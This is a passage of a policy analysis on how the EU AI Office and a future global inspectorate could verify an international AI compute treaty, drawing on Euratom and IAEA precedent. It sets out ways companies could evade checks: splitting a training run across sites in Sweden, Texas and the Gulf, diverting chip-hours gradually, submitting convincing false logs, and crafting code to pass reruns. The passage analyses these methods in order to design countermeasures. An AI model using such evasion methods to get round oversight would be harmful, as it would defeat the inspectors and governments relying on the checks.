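Governments also worry about spies among the inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. China could suspect an AI inspectorate of spying for the United States, which could in turn suspect the inspectorate's Chinese staff. In January 2025 the US government issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The next administration abandoned them four months later, but a future administration could still object if the AI Office passed American companies' secrets to an international body.

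The 1973 agreement gives Europe some control over who inspects its plants. The IAEA proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the Community has 30 days to respond. If the Community keeps refusing the proposed inspectors, the IAEA's Board can consider the matter.

This helps against an individual spy, but the Board can receive confidential information when necessary. Journalists regularly obtain the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran soon after the agency sends them to governments. An AI inspectorate's board would probably include China and the United States, so companies would have good reason to insist that their files never reach the board.

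### Four ways to answer one request

Suppose a future treaty limits training compute to 10^26 FLOP. The global inspectorate asks the AI Office how much compute a French company used to train its 400-billion-parameter model, and how well the model carried out cyberattacks in tests. The Office has the company's training logs and its own evaluation results. It could answer in four ways without sending the model's weights.

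| Answer | What it protects | What the inspectorate cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Send the whole file | The weights | Whether the company's logs are complete and genuine |
| Let inspectors read the file in Brussels | The weights, and the file against bulk copying | The same, and it cannot analyse the data at home |
| Test the model together | The weights and the training logs | How much compute the training took |
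| Send only a conclusion | Almost everything | Whether the conclusion is right |

With the whole file, inspectors could recalculate the compute, look for gaps in the logs, compare the logs with records from other countries, and return to the file years later. Full transfer is closest to what Euratom does, but it carries the greatest security risk and still leaves the inspectorate with only the company's own account of the training run.

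Having inspectors read the file in Brussels makes bulk theft much harder, though they could still remember a compute figure. The legal problem remains, because an official who shows a secret to an outsider has disclosed it, even if the document stays in the room. The Office might also delete the file before the inspectors' second visit, so an agreement would need the nuclear rule that documents remain available.

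Inspectors could detect changes to a log between visits by taking home a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. The hash does not reveal the contents of a long log, but if someone altered a single figure, the log would no longer match it. The hash cannot show that the log was accurate in the first place.

In a joint test, the inspectorate gets its evidence from the model itself. Its staff could choose some of the questions shortly before the test and watch the model answer them on the company's servers. If the company gives them access directly, voluntarily or because the treaty requires it, the Office does not have to transfer anything.

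Without such access, the Commission could try to appoint an inspector as one of its outside experts, but that inspector would have to keep the results secret from the inspectorate, which defeats the purpose. A joint test also would not answer the question about compute, so the inspectors would still need to see the logs.

The fourth answer could be a single sentence: the training took less than 10^26 FLOP, and the test results were below the treaty's danger level. This is the easiest to share. Under the July amendment, the Office already has to publish the main content of its formal decisions on AI systems, without the confidential parts. It could add that the compute was between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which would tell competitors the figure only to within a factor of ten. But the inspectorate would have only the Office's word, and governments that distrust the Office would have no reason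 to trust the result. Euratom's critics objected to this kind of self-inspection.

The EU AI Office could send the inspectorate its conclusions about all models and let inspectors choose some of the files to read in Brussels. This would protect most secrets and still allow some checking. Suppose the Office reports on 40 models and inspectors pick eight files at random. If one conclusion is false, they have a 20 percent chance of opening the file behind it. If four are false, the chance of opening at least one of the four files is 61 percent. Inspectors would still have to notice the error, and a company that had given the Office convincing false logs would probably deceive them as well.

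## Whether a regional body could verify compute and models for a global AI regime

Most of the AI Office's information comes from companies. A global treaty would need firmer evidence, and since 2024 researchers have published many plans for collecting it. Most start with chips, because they are harder to hide than a model's weights. A developer can carry the weights out on a portable drive, but training the model takes a building, a power line and thousands of chips.

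### What the proposals would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would have inspectors locate AI chips, check that known chips are not carrying out a forbidden training run, and confirm that the model they test is the one the company uses. Inspectors could start the first job almost at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer could spread one run over many buildings. Most of their other methods still need years of research.

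Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate declared from undeclared computing, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. For declared computing, inspectors would check that a company trained its model in the way it reported. They would also have to establish that known data centres did nothing else and that nobody was running a hidden one. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

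- security features inside the chips, which can record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signs of activity
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon. A determined cheat could probably get around the chip features, devices and sensors until engineers have done much more work on them.

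Verification depends as much on consent as on technology. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose permission they need. A government can study satellite pictures and customs records without asking anyone, but it needs the other country's agreement to inspect a data centre and chipmakers' help to put location trackers in chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system modelled on the IAEA that combines inspections with component tracking and identity checks on customers who rent computing power.

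*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight verification proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and only three include repeating parts of a declared training run. All eight are weakest at detecting hidden computing capacity. Satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because such sites need unusually large cooling equipment. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips might remain without a traceable owner.

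Regional bodies hardly appear in these plans. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave institutions aside, and Wasil and colleagues list institutional design as future work. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) comes closest to giving regional bodies a role. Under this plan, governments regulate their own AI companies, an International AI Agency monitors the regulators, and only countries that pass may import the most advanced chips. The agency would grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes that includes the EU AI Office and the institutes of Japan, Canada and others. The Office would therefore take part more or less as another national regulator, without the special position that Euratom negotiated.

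There is room for a more ambitious regional role. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties, expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection regimes. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts audits under EU law as one form of verification but warns that companies' self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

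### Checking a 29-day training run

Suppose a company declares a training run on 10,000 chips. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and real training uses about 40 percent of that. Together they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second,

and they reach the AI Act's threshold after

10^25 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Inspectors who arrive a month later find the chips busy with something else. They have to rely on records, ideally from people who do not work for the developer:

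| Record | What it should show | What would contradict the declaration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | 10,000 chips delivered to this site | The seller or customs recorded 14,000 | Misses smuggled and older chips |
| Power | About 10 megawatts for 29 days, or 7 gigawatt-hours | The same load for another month | Does not show what the chips computed |
| Job logs | 6.9 million chip-hours on this run | Missing hours, or results that nobody can reproduce | The company writes them |

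Each record covers a weakness in another. A developer can delete a job from the log, but the electricity bill will still include the power the job used. The bill does not show whether the chips trained a model or answered customers' questions, so inspectors also need the log.

Power is also a poor measure of compute. If the chips ran at 30 percent of full speed instead of 40, the same month of operation would have produced only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, while at 50 percent it would have produced 1.25 × 10^25. Wasil and colleagues think energy figures may catch only large violations, and Baker and colleagues list a better way of estimating how close to full speed chips run among the unsolved problems. By comparison, a uranium fuel factory can account for its uranium to within about 0.3 percent.

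Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping accounts in chip-hours. A data centre would list everything its chips did and then argue that too few hours remain for a forbidden run. With invented figures for one month:

| Entry | Chip-hours (million) |
|---|---|
| Capacity: 10,000 chips for 30 days | 7.2 |
| Minus declared training | − 3.5 |
| Minus answering customers' requests | − 2.8 |
| Minus idle time and repairs | − 0.4 |
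| Unaccounted for | 0.5 |

Half a million chip-hours is enough for about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7 percent of the threshold. But a company could divert compute gradually, as a thief might steal uranium in small amounts. If half a million chip-hours went missing from one site each month, they would add up to a full run after 14 months. A company with ten such sites would need six weeks.

The account's accuracy also depends on its largest entries, so inspectors would want to test the declared training by repeating some of it. Suppose the company saves its model 1,000 times during the run. Inspectors choose 60 of the 1,000 stretches between saves at random, rerun them from the saved copies and check whether the results match. If the company has misreported 50 stretches, inspectors have a 96 percent chance of choosing at least one of them. The reruns take 6 percent of the original compute, or about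 five weeks on 500 chips. Both the company and the inspectors have to trust those chips, however, and Baker and colleagues say that someone still has to build such clusters. They also want better ways to detect code and data that a cheat has designed to pass a rerun.

A company could avoid much of this by splitting the run. It could put 4,000 of the chips in Sweden, 3,000 in Texas and 3,000 in the Gulf. After 29 days the Swedish site would have performed 4 × 10^24 FLOP and each of the others 3 × 10^24, so every site would be below the threshold. A European ledger would record the Swedish chips, power and hours correctly and show nothing wrong. The AI Act counts all the compute that goes into a model, wherever the company uses it, but the AI Office would have to rely on the company's own account of the part used outside Europe.

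If the sites train together, they have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the run, which network records might reveal. Scher and Thiergart also propose a physical barrier. Chips would be split into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside, which is enough for sending text to customers but not for joint training. A company could still train in Sweden first and then copy the weights to Texas to continue. This would take only one large file transfer, which is easy to miss among a data centre's ordinary traffic.

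Euratom matches every shipment of uranium with a receipt, and a global inspectorate could do something similar for model weights. Each declared training run would include a hash of its starting weights and another of its final weights. If the Texas run started from the Swedish result, its starting hash would match the Swedish run's final hash, and the inspectorate would add the compute from both runs together. The company could falsely claim that the Texas run started from scratch, but then a rerun of the first part of training should fail to reproduce it. The matching has to happen at the global level because no regional body would hold both entries.

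The verification task depends heavily on the limit chosen. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in three days but would need almost eight years to reach the highest.

### Five tasks for the AI Office

The Office is closest to being ready to collect declarations. Developers must already notify the Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which two of the eight proposals would require a licence. Belfield expects that regulators can focus on the five to ten biggest companies, so a safety unit of about 40 people could read every notice. But the amended act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a foreign developer's model only if the developer puts it on the EU market. A treaty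 would need declarations of all large training runs, including those for models that developers keep for internal use.

A regional body would also need declarations of hardware. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. The equivalent of a uranium plant's stock list is an inventory of every chip, server and cooling system in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because it requires a central body that can compel companies to report. This obstacle is smaller for the EU than for the world as a whole, because the EU already has a central body and could pass a law giving it that power.

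Without those inventories, the Office cannot account for chips or compute. It can ask a developer how it calculated a compute figure, but it has no chip register or meters to check the answer against. Its power to request information about models applies to their developers, not to the companies that sell chips or rent out data centres. EU energy law has required larger data centres to report their electricity use since 2024, but these reports give yearly totals. A 29-day run would be about 8 percent of the total for a 10-megawatt site.

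*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as ready for use now but labour-intensive. The number of inspectors needed depends on the size of the smallest site covered. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which was probably too low even then. If a tenth of them were in the EU, and two inspectors spent a week at each one four times a year, the work would take 1,300 to 5,300 inspector-days a year. That is 6 to 24 full-time inspectors, roughly in line with what the IAEA once used in Euratom's countries. If the treaty covered sites with as few as 100 chips, the same calculation would give about 180 to 530 inspectors. One of the eight proposals would begin monitoring at 16 H100 chips.

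The Office's legal powers are strongest in model testing, where it can demand access to models, including their weights. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to consult the AI Board first. But the Office is short of people who can use that access. The Commission has invited outside firms to bid for work on AI safety, including tests of AI agents, so it evidently does not expect to do all of this work itself.

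Money for contractors will not remove the underlying difficulty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that an inspector must be as capable as the inspected party to check a model's capabilities, but not to check physical material. Anyone with a good scale can tell that a drum is 5 kg short, but a tester who fails to make a model write attack code may have found a safe model or may have prompted it badly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of AI verification.

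The law falls furthest short of what a treaty would need on site access, since the Office's right to enter premises covers neither model development nor sites outside the EU. The Office's cybersecurity specialists could probably learn to check a data centre, but they would then have less time to test models. Video inspections would save some travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established and as intrusive for the operator mainly during setup. Someone would still have to visit occasionally to check that the cameras showed the right building.

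Reporting a breach would take few staff, but the AI Office has no one to report to and no rule about what to report. As a starting point, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes closer scrutiny when compute patterns do not fit the declared work, when a credible outsider reports a violation, when a company fails to send a required report, or when a run exceeds the agreed threshold. Euratom's inspectors must report a suspected loss of nuclear material above an agreed weight. A fixed list matters more for the AI Office because the Commission also negotiates trade with Washington and might prefer not to report an American company during a dispute. If the treaty made reporting automatic, officials would have less opportunity to delay.

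### Shared inspection on the Euratom pattern

An EU law and an agreement with a future inspectorate could supply the missing powers. Under an arrangement like the New Partnership Approach, which ended duplicate nuclear inspections, checks at the Swedish data centre might work as follows:

1. The operator sends the AI Office a monthly list of its chips and how it used them. The Office passes on the entries that the treaty requires.
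2. One inspector, from either organisation, counts the chips and checks the seals on behalf of both.
3. The global inspectorate reads a power meter that it owns and has sealed itself.
4. It chooses which stretches of a declared run to repeat, after the company has handed in its log.
5. The two organisations test the finished model together on the company's servers and write separate conclusions.

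The division follows from which checks inspectors can repeat. If the global inspectorate doubts a European colleague's chip count, it can have the chips recounted the following week, but it cannot go back and measure last month's electricity use. "One job, one person" therefore suits chip counts, while the global inspectorate needs its own electricity meter from the first day. The cluster for repeating training runs is a harder case, because sharing one would cost less than running two, but a single hidden fault in it could mislead both organisations.

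Outsiders would probably object to self-inspection by the EU, as the Soviet Union did with Euratom. The EU has little reason to hide violations by American developers, who are more likely to complain that it is too strict. A government in Beijing or Washington could more reasonably suspect it of leniency towards Mistral, or towards data centres that European governments have paid for. Separate meters and random reruns would address this suspicion well for hardware, but less well for model tests, where the choice of questions can decide the result. The global inspectorate would therefore need its own testers to contribute some of the questions.

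### American and Chinese inspectors

A different design, modeled on ABACC, would have rivals inspect each other. The United States and China, for example, could each send inspectors to count the other's chips. Both sides would have a strong reason to look carefully, and the two governments could agree to this without waiting for the rest of the world.

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) considers a demanding form of verification in which the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a compute threshold in advance and let the other side monitor it. Daley assumes in this example that both prefer fewer surprises, but acknowledges that a large enough lead in AI might give one side a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believes this has a strong motive to cheat.

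AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspections of whole laboratories already make a slowdown technically possible, and that China would have a strong incentive to accept a mutual audit if the United States slowed down first. Resende is a reason for doubt, because Brazil kept its centrifuges there behind screens after more than a decade of inspections by Argentina, a friendly neighbour. An AI laboratory has more secrets than an enrichment hall, and the inspectors would come from the country that most wants to learn them.

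A mutual count of chips would be easier to accept than an audit of a whole laboratory, but it could still expose violations of American export controls, because an American inspector would record the serial numbers of chips in a Chinese data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends testing verification on exported chips first, so that the methods are ready for a later treaty. This is sensible engineering, but Chinese officials might then regard treaty inspections as export enforcement. A promise not to use inspection records in export cases would help if they believed it.

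The United States and China would also reveal unequal amounts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that attribute about 6 percent of frontier chips to China (1.12 million of 20.2 million). Argentina and Brazil could insist on equal treatment partly because their nuclear industries were of similar size. An American government might object that Chinese inspectors would see much more than American inspectors would, while a Chinese government might object that each visit would be more revealing because its stock is smaller.

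After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A Brookings event on 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), covered how the two countries were moving forward with both. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation and considers even agreed "red lines" too much to hope for in the next phase.

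China may also have no suitable institution to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists nine Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies with a stake in the subject and finds that none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. It expects a process of at least one to two years, leading to several loosely connected arrangements rather than a single treaty.

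ABACC took longer than that. According to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*, the 1980 agreement, made 11 years before the agency existed, led to informal meetings of technical experts. Scientists designed the mutual inspections and officials later turned them into policy, according to VeSPoTec, a German research group on nuclear verification. Something like this early stage may be under way for AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, dated 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers set out three approaches the two countries could develop together: oversight, mathematical proof, and checks built into the computing infrastructure. They say that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing.

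Even a successful bilateral agency would miss a training run that a company split between Sweden, Texas and the Gulf, because its inspectors would visit only Texas. It would need partners elsewhere, and the AI Office is the obvious partner in Europe.

### How much of the world's compute Europe could check

Europe has only a small part of the computing power that a treaty would cover. An early 2025 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, based on an incomplete list of large AI clusters, placed about 75 percent of the clusters' computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China. That left about 10 percent for Europe and the rest of the world, though the share may have changed since. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier chips, of which 15.7 million belong to companies that researchers could name, 1.12 million to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of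 smaller and unknown owners. This count does not show Europe's share because it groups chips by owner, and American companies run many of the data centres in Europe.

Even a perfect European inspectorate would therefore leave about nine-tenths of the problem to others. ABACC also covers a small part of the world's nuclear material and is still considered useful, but it inspects the two countries that posed the main nuclear risk in its region, whereas the main risk from AI training comes from outside Europe.

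Europe matters more further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips, since there are fewer machines than chips and a chip factory is harder to hide than a small data centre. A European body could keep the register of these machines and match each delivery with a receipt, as Euratom has done with uranium for decades. It would depend on inspectors elsewhere to confirm that a machine was still in its declared factory in Taiwan or Arizona, and the Dutch government would have to share control over an area it has treated as a matter of national security.

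The EU's other source of influence is its market. A developer that wants European customers has to respond to the AI Office, wherever it trained its model. This gives the Office access to many more models than Europe's share of chips suggests. But a developer could escape this influence by keeping its most capable model for internal research, selling it only in other countries, or supplying it to an army. These are some of the models that a treaty on dangerous AI would most need to cover. The IAEA's rights, by contrast, come from agreements with governments and apply even if a plant never sells anything abroad.

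No other region has a body that can inspect AI companies, but this is a smaller problem than it seems because the countries with the most compute could each use a national authority, as most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do. A global inspectorate would then deal directly with the United States and China, and with the EU on behalf of its 27 member countries. This works as long as other governments do not see the EU's role as a privilege. They would have reason to complain if it led to fewer inspections in Europe before the AI Office had shown that it could do the work.

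### Treaties move more slowly than AI

Europe's 1973 nuclear agreement with the IAEA took almost four years to come into effect, and the additional protocols took almost six. These delays did little harm because the significant quantity for plutonium stayed at 8 kg.

A compute threshold can become outdated in that time, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute. Suppose a dangerous ability requires the 10,000-chip run today and the compute it needs falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, 370 of the same chips would be enough, and no satellite could pick out the building. After six years, the time Europe needed for the additional protocols, a developer would need only 14, and inspectors cannot search the world for groups that small. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as thresholds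 fall, while tracking new chips from the factory keeps working much longer.

Rapid growth in computing power helps the inspectors if the treaty instead limits only the largest training runs. These runs have been growing, and Belfield thought in 2024 that a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP and 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people, which no government could hide. A limit on the very largest runs would therefore remain easy to check for years. A ban on a particular ability would become harder to check every year, so governments that want one might have to restrict research into better algorithms as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they could check such restrictions, which would be very different work from counting chips.

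Negotiators can also leave numerical thresholds out of the treaty, as Argentina and Brazil did with ABACC's detailed procedures. An AI treaty could set out the duties to make declarations and admit inspectors, and let a technical committee lower the threshold each year. Governments would have to trust the committee, since every reduction would bring more of their companies under inspection.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons from nuclear agreements for AI, recommends building an incomplete system early, with the authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. Without waiting for a treaty, the EU could start a register of large groups of chips, put sealed meters in a few willing data centres and invite foreign inspectors to watch. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, whereas Euratom had been inspecting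 the Community's plants for 17 years when the IAEA began work there, and the IAEA had to rely on Euratom's experience.
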